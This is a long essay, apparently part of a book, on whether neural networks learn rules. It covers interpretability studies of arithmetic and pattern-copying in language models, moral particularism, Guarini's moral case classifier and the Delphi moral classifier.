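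The network did not use this procedure at first. It soon answered all its training pairs correctly but did badly on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training set, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues traced the change by removing the five circles from the output at different points in training and measuring the loss on the training pairs. During the first 1,400 passes, the loss kept falling even without the circles, so the network was memorising the pairs. Over the next 8,000 passes, removing the circles raised the loss more and more, although the complete network still answered the training pairs correctly. The network was gradually starting to use the circles for sums it had already memorised. It discarded the memorised answers only after this stage. It did so because the training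 procedure penalised large weights, and its accuracy on new pairs then jumped.

So for thousands of passes, the network's answers to the training pairs stayed correct while the mechanism behind them changed. The sudden jump in accuracy came from a mechanism that had been growing for a long time. At least in this network, the speed of a change in behaviour was a poor guide to its cause, although the dispute over Adam's first "-ed" errors assumed that it was informative.

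### Several imperfect copies

A small change to the network can produce a different procedure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied modular addition with 59 positions. One of their networks used the clock procedure, but another, with fixed attention, averaged the two numbers' positions instead of adding their angles. They called this the pizza procedure because the network finds the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the average.

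The pizza procedure has trouble adding numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. On an ordinary clock, the average of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the average of 2 and 8, so the average doesn't determine whether the sum is 8 or 10. A clock with 59 positions has no exact opposites, but near-opposites cause similar trouble. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent right, while the clock network got every sum right.

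The common cause is less clear in the pizza network. Each circle fails on pairs a certain distance apart, but the network still adds correctly because its circles fail on different pairs. The circles form one mechanism only when counted together. Together they compute addition rather than store a list of sums, but no single circle covers the whole rule.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and pizza procedures are versions of a single method. On their account, each hidden unit responds to a group of possible answers, and the network picks the answer that the groups have in common. They compare this to finding a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Their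 account may well be right, but a description general enough to cover both networks leaves out the blind spots. To test for a common cause, we need the more detailed description, which includes where each part fails.

### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Language models learn ordinary arithmetic from text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined how four models, including Llama3-8B, answer problems such as "226 − 68 =". They first used patching to find the circuit involved. For example, they ran the model on "226 − 68 =" but gave one component the activation it had for "21 + 17 =", then measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. The resulting circuit retained 96 per cent of the model's performance when they replaced everything outside it with average activations.

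Nikankin and colleagues then used a probe on Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, and could reliably recover the correct answer only from about the sixteenth layer onwards. They therefore looked at individual units in the later layers and found that about 200 in each layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for the model to answer correctly.

Most of these units responded to a simple numerical pattern. One became active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when a number fell within a certain range. "226 − 68" fits several of these patterns, and each matching unit slightly raises the score of 158 until 158 has the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They assigned 91 per cent of the important units to at least one kind of pattern.

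To test the account, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the units for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and fell less on other problems. It did not fall to zero, partly because units for other patterns still supported the right answer. In any ablation study, disabling one part may have little effect, even if that part normally plays a role, when other parts also contribute to the answer. They therefore also disabled units for several of the patterns that a problem fitted, and accuracy dropped much further.

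If they are right, these models have no realised rule for addition, because different sums depend on different collections of units. This resembles Albright and Hayes's program, which had many narrow rules, but the program also had a broad rule for unfamiliar verbs. A unit for results between 150 and 180 helps with thousands of problems, so the model does not simply memorise sums either.

However, classifying units one at a time can make a shared procedure look like several separate ones. In Nanda and colleagues' network, most hidden units also respond to only some pairs of numbers. Someone who examined them individually might describe each as a narrow rule and miss the circles they all contribute to.

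Other studies suggest that language models use a more unified procedure. *Close enough?* (2026) describes evidence that models place numbers on a helix, a spring-shaped curve, and combine the helices for two numbers to form the helix for their sum. It also cites work that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sets out the evidence for both general procedures and heuristics, and tries to connect the two by following addition through the layers of Llama-3-8B. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use wave-like features of this kind, but think they only partly produce the answer. Their experiments make it unlikely, though not impossible, that the models they studied use a single mechanism for all sums.

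### Copying any word

The past-tense rule applies to any verb, and Pinker and Prince had argued that a network without variables could not represent such a rule. A pattern that applies to any word is therefore a good test. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B two short sequences that followed the same pattern, then an unfinished third. For example, after "lamp river lamp" and "stone green stone", the model should complete "cloud table" with "cloud". They called this pattern ABA and also tested ABB, in which the last word repeats the second. They chose the words at random so that no familiar association could supply the answer. The model was right 95 per cent of the time.

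Yang and colleagues looked for the mechanism among the model's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. They propose that three kinds of head work in turn. The first marks each word as an A or a B by its place in the pattern, whatever the word is. The second uses the examples to predict whether an A or a B comes next. The third finds the word that currently fills that place.

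Yang and colleagues used patching to test whether certain heads carry the answer word itself or its place in the pattern. They used a second kind of prompt, such as "river lamp lamp", "green stone stone" and "table cloud", which follows the ABB pattern but also has the answer "cloud". They took the heads' activations from a prompt like this and put them into a prompt like the first one. If the heads carried the word, the model should still favour "cloud". If they carried the place, the model should move towards "table", the second word of the first prompt's unfinished sequence. Patching the first two kinds of head moved the model towards "table".

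Yang and colleagues also disabled heads one after another, starting with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they disabled the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to disable nearly all of them to cause the same drop.

These results come close to meeting the common-cause standard, because the same heads work with arbitrary words. But the heads' outputs contain some information about the particular words, so the As and Bs are not perfectly abstract. The main patching and ablation tests also used only 20 prompts each and averaged the results, which could hide words that the mechanism handles badly. The heads handle both ABA and ABB, and the model must get the pattern from each prompt, so the results are better evidence of a general mechanism for following patterns in a prompt than of a rule stored in the weights,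 as a past-tense rule would be.

### Do these count as symbols?

Yang and colleagues suggest that their results may resolve the dispute between symbolic and connectionist theories, since the network seems to have learned its own way of processing symbols. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) make a broader case using Smolensky's tensor products, the codes that could distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". Smolensky, a co-author, originally proposed them as a way to design networks. McCoy and colleagues asked whether ordinary networks learn such codes without being designed to.

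One test used networks that reverse lists of letters. The first half of each network turns the list into a code, and the second half produces the reversed list from it. McCoy and colleagues fitted a tensor-product formula to the codes, then gave the second half the formula's output in place of the real code. They applied versions of this method to small networks and seven language models, and report that the substitution changed the networks' behaviour little, if at all. They also edited a code directly. After they moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in the code for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

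This is strong evidence for structured codes, and the successful edits show that the networks use the structure. But the network's second half still does the reversing, and the formula doesn't explain how. Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguished the symbols a classical machine works on from the rules it applies to them, and McCoy and colleagues' results mainly concern the symbols.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that symbolic theories describe the problems that people and networks solve, while the processes inside networks only approximate the symbolic solutions. They expect the truth to lie somewhere between the view that networks simply implement symbol systems and the view that symbols can be eliminated, and they say that researchers still need a philosophical account of when one kind of system implements another. McCoy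 and Taylor Webb worked on both this paper and Yang and colleagues' study, so some researchers who have found symbol-like mechanisms still consider the question open.

### Two procedures in the same network

Quine worried that two grammars could fit the same sentences equally well. Interventions provide evidence beyond the sentences, but sometimes more than one account still fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One of several ways to compute it is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is.

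The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to try every possible circuit and many ways of interpreting its units. They tested two candidate procedures by changing a step in the procedure, changing the corresponding activations in the network, and comparing the outputs. For both procedures, the outputs always matched at more than one location in the network. Many circuits also reproduced the network's answers without error.

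Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be matched to any procedure if the map between the network's states and the procedure's steps can be arbitrarily complicated. The map can then do the computing that researchers hoped to find in the network. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only simple, linear maps, like the weighted sums in Kim and Lee's study. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in which a trained language model codes such a step non-linearly, but it describes small networks that use non-linear codes. Allowing only linear maps is therefore sensible but not guaranteed to be right.

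This problem affects the common-cause test less than it affects a full account of a network's procedure. The test checks whether the same part of the network serves all the cases, and two descriptions of that part may agree on the answer. Uncertainty about which part produces the behavior is more serious, but researchers can reduce it by testing the network with only that part and then without it, as Nanda and colleagues did. The network still performed well when they kept only the ten directions, but its performance was destroyed when they removed only those directions. If another circuit had been able to do the job alone, the network would still have performed well after the removal.

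### States that never normally occur

An intervention can also mislead by putting the network into a state that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose two units' activations, plotted as a point, always stay within 1 of the centre. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible. If we patch the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, outside the normal range. Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention produced states outside the normal range in real networks.

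Altered states that differ from natural ones are harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. But they can activate a pathway that real inputs never activate, and that pathway might produce the answer the researcher predicted. The experiment would then seem to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't ordinarily use. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty that keeps altered states close to natural ones, though they offer this only as a first step.

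Yang and colleagues' patching carries some of this risk. The activations they moved came from real prompts, but the resulting mixture may be one that no single prompt would produce. Their account also has support from the unaltered model, where they recorded which words the heads drew on. At the third word of an example, the first kind of head drew mainly on the first word in ABA patterns and on the second word in ABB patterns, as their account predicts. The risk seems smaller for Nanda and colleagues' network, because removing everything except the circles slightly improved its answers, and an unnatural state would be more likely to make them worse.

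## Guarini's moral case network and the dispute over moral principles

Moral philosophers were debating whether people need principles to tell right from wrong while cognitive scientists argued over whether children need a rule to form past tenses such as "walked". In the 1990s, some of the philosophers began to cite neural networks as evidence that people do not need moral principles. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, later tested this idea by training small networks to classify acts of killing and letting die.

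### Two kinds of principle

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, distinguishes two kinds of moral principle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. Suppose you promised to meet a friend for lunch but missed it because you stopped to help an injured stranger. If the principle against breaking promises is exceptionless, which Dancy calls "absolute", every act of breaking a promise is wrong overall, so you acted wrongly however badly the stranger was hurt. If the principle is contributory, breaking the promise only counts against what you did. Helping the stranger counts in favour of it, and you have to judge which matters more.

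Particularists think morality needs neither kind of moral principle. Their main argument is holism, the claim that a feature can count for one act, count against another and make no difference to a third. For example, the fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it. But if the law interferes with people's private lives, the same fact may be a reason to do it, as a protest. Dancy allows that some features might always count the same way, but denies that morality depends on such features.

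Holism alone doesn't rule out principles, because a principle might govern how a feature's role changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives Kant as a possible example. On one reading, he thought that making someone happy counts in favour of an act if the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. The role of happiness would then vary from case to case according to a principle.

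### Moral skill without rules

In *Rules*, the philosopher Paul Churchland gives three arguments against the idea that moral knowledge consists of rules. First, many animals know what behaviour their group accepts, although they have no language to express a rule. Second, skilled pianists and chess players cannot write down rules that would make someone else skilled. Third, no creature could search a vast stock of rules and apply the relevant ones in the time it has to act.

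Churchland proposes that moral knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between neurons. He illustrates this with a network that recognises emotions in faces. Its 4,096 input units each connect to 80 units in a middle layer, making 327,680 connections. The middle layer connects to five output units, one for each emotion. All the connections in a layer work at once, so the network does not search through rules about eyebrows and mouths. He thinks people recognise cruelty or evasiveness in much the same way.

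These are good arguments against explicitly stated rules, but a network could still realise a rule in how it computes. The network that learned modular addition, as on a clock, had no list of rules to search, yet it produced all its answers with one mechanism.

Andy Clark, another philosopher sympathetic to connectionism, thought that Churchland's side had undervalued stated rules. According to Tsu's *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, Clark argued in 1996 that people need rules to solve moral problems together. For example, a doctor and a nurse who disagree about what to tell a patient can discuss whether "patients have a right to know" applies to this patient, even though they cannot compare the connections in their brains. Clark developed the argument in 2000, treating short verbal rules as tools that direct attention and help people train and correct their moral skill, even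 though the rules describe that skill incompletely.

Tsu accepts that people use such rules but thinks they are too weak to threaten particularism. A particularist can agree that rough summaries are useful and still deny that good judgement depends on them. That seems right, though Clark identifies an ability that a network without language lacks, the ability to discuss a case with others.

### The argument from going on to new cases

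Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave the best-known argument that particularists cannot explain moral learning. Their *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000, begins with someone who learns that an act breaks a promise and judges it wrong. The person judges it right after learning that breaking the promise saved a life, then wrong again after learning that many more people died as a result. Each change of judgement follows from new information about what happened, described without moral terms.

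1. People learn to use words such as "right" from a limited number of examples.
2. Competent judges can then apply these words to cases they have never met.
3. They do so by responding to the descriptive features of those cases.
4. If right acts had no descriptive pattern in common, the examples would give a learner nothing to carry over to a new case.
5. So there is a pattern, and competent judges have learned it, even if they cannot state it.

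Berko had made a similar argument about children who could say "gutches". Jackson, Pettit and Smith concluded that particularism is false, because a pattern that connects descriptive features with rightness gives us a principle.

Particularists have disputed the inference that if we can learn a moral concept from examples, those examples must share a pattern. Dancy's *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), published before the argument it answers, maintains that learning moral concepts from examples does not require the kind of similarity that only a believer in principles can accept. In his encyclopedia article, Dancy compares moral knowledge to knowing the word "and". English speakers know that "and" does one thing in "two and two make four" and another in "the smoke rose higher and higher", and they can understand new uses without finding a core meaning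 common to all of them. He thinks a person experienced in moral judgment similarly knows a range of differences that cruelty can make.

The comparison shows that a learner can cope with variety, but not that the variety has no pattern, and a linguist might well find one. Dancy needed to explain how a learner could get from old cases to new ones, and in 1999 and 2004 he suggested that neural networks might provide the explanation. As Guarini describes the suggestion, a network might learn to classify new moral cases without any moral principles. The training procedure is a rule, but it is a rule for adjusting connections and has no moral content.

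### When is a pattern a principle?

Some kind of pattern is easy to find. Nearly all moral philosophers agree that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. We could therefore imagine a list that fully describes every possible act and gives the correct verdict on each. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both sides refuse to call this list a principle, because it is full of irrelevant details and explains nothing. The list resembles the phrase book of 100 sentences, except that it may be endless.

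In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short and simple enough for people to use when they reason consciously about what to do. His extreme example of a principle that fails this test is 1,000 encyclopedia volumes long, and he thinks even one volume would probably be too long. The limit depends on human minds and could change if our minds did. A computer might make good use of a 1,000-volume principle, which would be about as long as 200 million lines of program code.

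With this limit, the argument from new cases is no longer enough by itself to establish principles. The weights of a trained network determine its verdict on every possible input, so in one sense they are a statement of the pattern it has learned. Printed at the density of Guarini's volumes, the 70 billion weights of Llama3-70B would fill 350,000 volumes. Guarini's network has only about 800 weights, which would fit on two pages. Nobody could reason with those pages either, so the limit has to apply to complexity as well as length.

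The limit also helps determine how many exceptions a contributory principle can have. Guarini distinguishes conditions that switch a feature's contribution on or off from those that only change its strength. If circumstances beyond your control make it impossible to keep a promise, this may switch off the usual reason against breaking it. Planning a murder in advance, by contrast, makes the killing count more heavily against the act. For Guarini, a contributory standard gives only the direction in which a feature counts, so it can hold even if the list of conditions that affect strength is endless. But people must be able to survey the list of conditions that switch the contribution on or off.

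This is a reasonable test of whether people could use a principle. It doesn't show whether a network has a realised rule, because that depends on the network's mechanism, not on whether we can describe it. A description of one mechanism might fill 1,000 volumes, and a one-line principle might fit the verdicts of many different mechanisms.

### Jack, Jill and 326 cases

Guarini published his first moral networks in 2006. He concluded that a network could classify some cases without using principles, but that principles best explain how people revise their classifications. His fullest analysis, from 2013, examines a later version called the Moral Case Classifier.

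The cases involve two people, Jack and Jill, and two actions, killing and allowing to die. There are six possible motives, such as revenge and self-defence, and eight possible consequences, such as the suffering of many innocents. Guarini gave each of these 18 phrases its own vector, a list of numbers for the eight input units. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini 2013) lists these sample cases with their correct outputs.

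| Case | Correct output |
|---|---|
| Jill kills Jack to make money | −1 (impermissible) |
| Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge | −1 (impermissible) |
| Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent; the lives of many innocents are saved | 1 (permissible) |

The network reads a case one phrase at a time. After each phrase, it copies the activations of its 24 hidden units to 24 context units, which feed them back to the hidden units along with the next phrase. This lets the hidden units build up a representation of the whole case, which a single output unit uses to produce the verdict.

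Guarini tried two ways of training the network. In the first, the target output stayed at zero until the network had received the whole case. In the second, the network had to classify the case after each phrase, so the target could change as the case went on. The second method was always faster, and it successfully trained some networks that the first could not. Guarini could not train the network reliably with fewer than 24 hidden units.

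The training set contained 59 cases and the test set 267. Guarini's 2013 article does not give an overall accuracy rate or analyse the network's errors. This is a serious gap, because the errors of the past-tense networks were often the best evidence of how they worked. The article does report the results for one group of 66 test cases. The network classified as impermissible all 33 cases in which killing someone brought freedom from an imposed burden, and as permissible all 33 in which allowing someone to die brought the same freedom. The training set included four cases of each kind.

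Guarini based this group on a famous 1971 argument about abortion by the philosopher Judith Thomson. She asked readers to imagine this situation: music lovers have kidnapped you and connected you to a violinist who will die without the use of your kidneys. Thomson thought it permissible to disconnect yourself, and argued that abortion after rape is similar enough to be permissible too. Guarini gave the network the verdicts of someone who accepts the first judgement but rejects the second because they think disconnecting yourself allows a person to die, while abortion kills. He took no position on whether those verdicts are correct.

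### Which way does each phrase count?

The network classifies killing to escape a burden as unacceptable. On a contributory reading, killing counts against the act and outweighs freedom from the burden, which counts in its favour. The result would be the same if killing counted in favour of the act and freedom from the burden counted more heavily against it. The two phrases might also count against the act only in combination, with neither contributing separately.

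Guarini tested the phrases separately. When the network received "Jack kills Jill" with no motive or consequence, it classified the case as impermissible. He then replaced the action with a vector the network had not been trained on, so that the case read "Jill [blank] Jack and freedom from imposed burden results". The network classified this case as permissible. The two results fit the first reading and make the second implausible.

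A calculation with invented scores shows how contributory principles could produce all the results reported so far. Killing scores −3, allowing to die −1, revenge −2 and freedom from a burden +2. An act is permissible if its total is above zero.

| Case | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | −3 | Impermissible |
| Killing, freedom from a burden | −3 + 2 = −1 | Impermissible |
| Allowing to die, freedom from a burden | −1 + 2 = +1 | Permissible |
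| Blank, freedom from a burden | 0 + 2 = +2 | Permissible |
| Allowing to die, revenge | −1 − 2 = −3 | Impermissible |

Guarini does not claim that the network uses fixed scores like these. His weaker reading requires only that each phrase always counts in the same direction.

The two tests are less independent of the training than they seem. Guarini says that he never trained the network directly on cases like "Jack kills Jill". But every case of killing begins with those words or "Jill kills Jack", and his training method required verdicts on unfinished cases. If the network received a target right after the third phrase, its training already included a verdict on killing alone. The blank is a better test, though a vector that was not in the training could affect the network unpredictably.

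### A map of the cases

Guarini also examined the network's 24 hidden units. Their activations after the network has processed a complete case give that case's position in a 24-dimensional space. He used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these positions vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the next most variation, and so on. He drew each case as a coloured cone whose position, size, tilt and colours showed the case's values on the first 14 components.

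On the first component, every permissible case fell to the left of zero and every impermissible case to the right. Cases generally lay further right the more they contained phrases such as killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents. Self-defence, freedom from a burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved cases to the left. The fifth component also reflected combinations of phrases. Among permissible cases, those with freedom from a burden or the saving of many innocent lives scored high on it, and those with both scored higher still.

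One result surprised Guarini. In the case he studied most closely, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, but its position was closer to the permissible cases as a group. He measured closeness by the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how spread out a group is:

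D = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here x is the case's position, μ is the group's average position, and S records how widely the group spreads in each direction. In one dimension, the formula divides the distance from the average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the permissible cases average 0 with a standard deviation of 4, and the impermissible ones average 10 with a standard deviation of 1. A case at 7 is nearer to the impermissible average, but the formula puts it 7/4 = 1.75 from the permissible group and 3/1 = 3 from the impermissible one. So the result may partly reflect how widely each group spreads.

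Guarini proposed that the mismatch arises because the network weighs the phrases twice. Freedom from the burden outweighs killing in the hidden layer, but the connections to the output reverse that order. He thought something similar might happen in people who condemn abortion after rape but find Thomson's comparison persuasive.

A simpler explanation is that the case might lie near permissible ones just because the hidden layer records the phrases they share. The output unit computes a single weighted sum of the 24 hidden activations, so the verdict depends on a case's position along only one direction in the space. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a probe, that only the first of two hidden units connects to the output. If the permissible cases cluster around (1, 5) and the impermissible ones around (−1, 0), a case at (−0.2, 5) is classified as impermissible because its first number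 is negative. It is still much closer to the permissible cluster because they share a second number, which doesn't affect the verdict.

Guarini gives this explanation some support in his companion chapter, where he writes that the network had trained on many cases containing the phrases about burden, bed and privacy, and that many of these were permissible. In the main article he replies that the numbers could not have skewed the result, because cases with freedom from a burden were evenly divided between permissible and impermissible. But this balance doesn't cover the phrases about bed and privacy.

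The pattern along the first component is better evidence for contributory principles than the surprising distance is, because it matches the verdicts and individual phrases shift cases along the component in consistent directions. Still, Guarini's analysis describes the hidden states without altering them, so it can't show that one mechanism makes killing count against an act in every case.

### Could a case count only as a whole?

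Guarini used the map mainly to argue against the strongest forms of holism. He reasoned that if each case counted only as an indivisible whole, all cases would be equally similar to one another, and any three would lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The network's cases are not arranged this way. Adding "killing" moves a case in one direction and adding "freedom from a burden" moves it in another, which would be hard to explain if the parts made no separate contribution.

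A less extreme holist allows each feature to count separately within a case but denies that it has any tendency to count the same way in other cases. Guarini objects that someone who judged this way would have to store every case separately and could not classify new ones. His argument is close to that of Jackson, Pettit and Smith, but he concludes only that learners need tendencies they can carry from case to case, and he allows those tendencies to have exceptions.

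Dancy already accepts tendencies of this kind. On his moderate form of holism, a feature can count for or against an act by default. Other features sometimes change its direction, and only such a change needs explaining. Guarini responds with three versions of a story in which a large man blocks the only way out of a cave. In the first, the people trapped inside can escape only by killing him. In the second, they have to wound him gravely, and in the third, they only have to ask him to move. The first case seems much more like the second than the third. Guarini thinks the best explanation is that killing still counts against the act in the first case, even if saving everyone outweighs it. He adds that many of his colleagues ask him to explain why it still counts, although on Dancy's view only a change of direction should need explaining.

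The cave story makes it plausible that killing still counts against the act in that case, but Dancy can agree, since his theory doesn't say that defaults change whenever something outweighs them. The network can't settle the dispute either, because in the results Guarini reports, killing and freedom never switch between counting for and against an act. Those results fit a contributory principle and an undisturbed default equally well. Guarini also says he had not done enough analysis to determine whether some phrases strengthen or weaken others.

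Guarini also raises the possibility that a network might need strong general tendencies to master its cases, even though nobody could list all the conditions that alter those tendencies. Such a network would have the generality that believers in principles want, but they could not write it down. He regards this as a middle ground between the two sides and says there is no evidence that it is true of his own network.

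### Reasons the network cannot give

Even if the contributory reading is correct, the network has principles only implicitly. Guarini writes that it cannot represent its reasons or offer them to itself or anyone else. It can output "impermissible" but cannot add "because Jill killed Jack". In the terms used earlier, it may have realised rules but has no stated ones.

This matters most when someone changes their mind. A person who condemns abortion after rape may hear about the violinist, notice that the two cases seem alike, and ask whether any difference between them justifies different verdicts. If they find none, they may revise one of the verdicts. Guarini's network can place two cases close together, but it has no way to detect that it has classified them differently or to select which verdict to change. Its verdicts would change only if someone retrained it with different targets.

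Guarini suggests that a second system could read the hidden states and reason about them explicitly. It might also misread them, just as people sometimes discover to their surprise that their verdicts don't follow the principles they profess. This fits well with Clark's view of stated rules as tools for correcting a skill. But Guarini did not build the second system, so it remains unclear how it would work with the network.

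### What the vocabulary supplied

Guarini chose the network's 18 phrases, which already divide each case into morally relevant parts. The network never has to work out from a description of events that someone acted in self-defence or that the victims were innocent. Lachter and Bever had made a similar complaint about the sound code of the 1986 past-tense network. Neither code supplies everything, and Guarini's network still had to learn from the verdicts whether each phrase counts for or against an action. But the choice of phrases can determine whether contributory principles work at all.

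Suppose either of two medicines would cure a patient but both together would kill him. If the only phrases describing the cases are "gives the first medicine" and "gives the second medicine", no contributory principles fit the verdicts. Each medicine counts in favour of the act when the doctor gives it alone, and two features in favour cannot add up to a verdict against, whatever their strengths. If we add the phrases "the patient recovers" and "the patient dies", two simple contributory principles give the right verdicts. A network with hidden units could learn the verdicts from either set of phrases, so the ability to learn them supports neither side of the dispute. Guarini's phrases mostly describe outcomes, such as "many innocents suffer", which are the features most likely to count the same way every time.

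A short fixed list also excludes many of the cases particularists care about. Tsu argues that almost any feature can matter morally in the right context. Wearing yellow shoelaces normally doesn't matter, but it does if you promised your girlfriend to wear them on your date. No list prepared in advance would include every such feature. A defender of principles can answer that only the promise matters here and the shoelaces are how you keep it. Even so, a judge has to recognise that wearing them counts as keeping a promise, and Guarini's network is given that kind of information in its input.

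Guarini acknowledges the problem. In one of his examples, Jack rapes Jill and Huey enslaves Dewey. The two descriptions share no phrases, yet both acts violate someone's autonomy, their ability to direct their own life. A network that had not been trained on the concept could not use it to detect the similarity. He considers adding a separate system to extract such features, but the classifier would then need further training on cases that mention autonomy. A person who learns the concept, by contrast, may suddenly see many old cases differently. Guarini also notes that judging an act wrong might influence whether we see it as a violation of autonomy, so information may have to flow both ways between the separate system and the classifier.

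Guarini replies that these are limits of one network with 57 units, and that several networks working together might form a richer map of cases. He presents the work as a way to explore how moral reasons could be structured, not as an account of how they are structured in people. A small vocabulary is acceptable for that purpose, and the network shows that contributory tendencies can emerge from training on verdicts alone. It gives much weaker evidence that a system would find such tendencies if it had to pick out the relevant features itself, as classifiers trained on ordinary text must.

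## Delphi and language models as moral classifiers

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in 2021 in an attempt to build a moral classifier that works with ordinary sentences. Given "ignoring a phone call from my friend", Delphi answered "it's rude". With the added words "with whom I just had a fight", it answered "it's ok".

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues described Delphi in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), a preprint they later revised to answer critics, and more recently in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They wrote in the preprint that modern AI learns "implicit rules" from examples. In the corresponding sentence of the 2025 article they wrote "implicit patterns", and they now describe Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgements of people in the United States. The later wording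 is easier to defend because a pattern in the verdicts leaves open what produces them.

### Verdicts cut out of rules of thumb

Delphi began as T5-11B, a Google transformer with 11 billion weights, already trained on a large amount of text. A team including three of the Delphi researchers had trained it further on questions that require common sense. Jiang and colleagues then trained the resulting network on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements. Most of these judgements came from educated white Americans doing small paid tasks online.

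The largest source of Delphi's training data was the Social Chemistry dataset. Workers read short accounts of everyday situations, taken from sources such as an advice column and an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They wrote rules of thumb about these situations, for example that it's rude to run the blender at 5am. Jiang and colleagues split each rule in two, so that Delphi received "running the blender at 5am" and learned to produce "it's rude". Most of Delphi's training verdicts therefore came from stated rules, although usually very narrow ones.

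Delphi's training data also included whole rules. In its yes/no mode, Delphi learned to agree with statements such as "it's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" and to disagree with versions that a program had reversed, such as "it's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend". In its free-form mode, it classified a situation as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion and added a short comment.

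The collection is less varied than its size suggests. Social Chemistry has 292,000 rules about 104,000 situations, but it supplied more than 1.4 million of the training and test examples. Jiang and colleagues made the additional examples by combining actions with their contexts, turning statements into questions, and varying the grammar ("eating pizza", "ate pizza") so that small changes in wording would not affect the network's answers.

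### What 92.8 per cent measures

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was right on 92.8 per cent of unseen examples from the Norm Bank. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, scored 60.2 per cent without examples in its prompt and 82.8 per cent with 30. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 79.5 per cent without examples.

These figures mix human ratings with automatic scores. Delphi's 92.8 is the average percentage of its comments that most raters found plausible, which was 91.2 per cent for free-form comments and 94.3 per cent for yes/no comments. GPT-3's 82.8 is the same kind of average, but its 60.2 is the average of two automatic scores for choosing the right class. The table gives only automatic scores, in per cent.

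| System | Good, discretionary or bad | Bad or not bad | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 80.4 | 93.5 | 98.0 |
| GPT-3, 30 examples | 49.9 | 68.9 | 82.2 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 41.7 | 52.3 | 68.1 |
| Always the most common answer | 40.6 | 66.1 | 50.0 |

Delphi leads on every measure. But GPT-3 improved considerably when given 30 examples, which suggests that some of the gap comes from knowing how the Norm Bank's workers used their labels. Eating an apple, for instance, could reasonably be labeled good or discretionary. The comparison also doesn't cover current language models, which are several generations newer.

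Delphi reached 86.9 per cent accuracy with only 0.1 per cent of its training set, about 1,400 examples, and the full set raised this to 93.2 per cent. The network had probably learned a good deal from ordinary text about which acts people condemn, and needed the examples mainly to learn how to express it.

These results are evidence only of rule-like behaviour. The unseen examples came from the same sources as the training examples, so most resembled examples in the training set. Accuracy on unseen English verbs was limited as evidence for the same reason.

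### One more clause

Jiang and colleagues made a harder test by writing 259 situations by hand, starting with simple acts and adding or changing the context. Delphi condemned mowing the lawn late at night, for example, but not "if you live in the middle of nowhere". It was right on 88.7 per cent of these situations. GPT-3 was right on 75.4 per cent with three examples in its prompt and 72.6 per cent with 30. Jiang and colleagues report a 16.1-point lead for Delphi, but this is over GPT-3's weaker result. Its lead over the better one is 13.3 points.

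In a finer analysis in 2025, Jiang and colleagues found that when a new clause made people judge an act more or less favourably, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction. The size of the change also matched in 74.5 per cent of cases.

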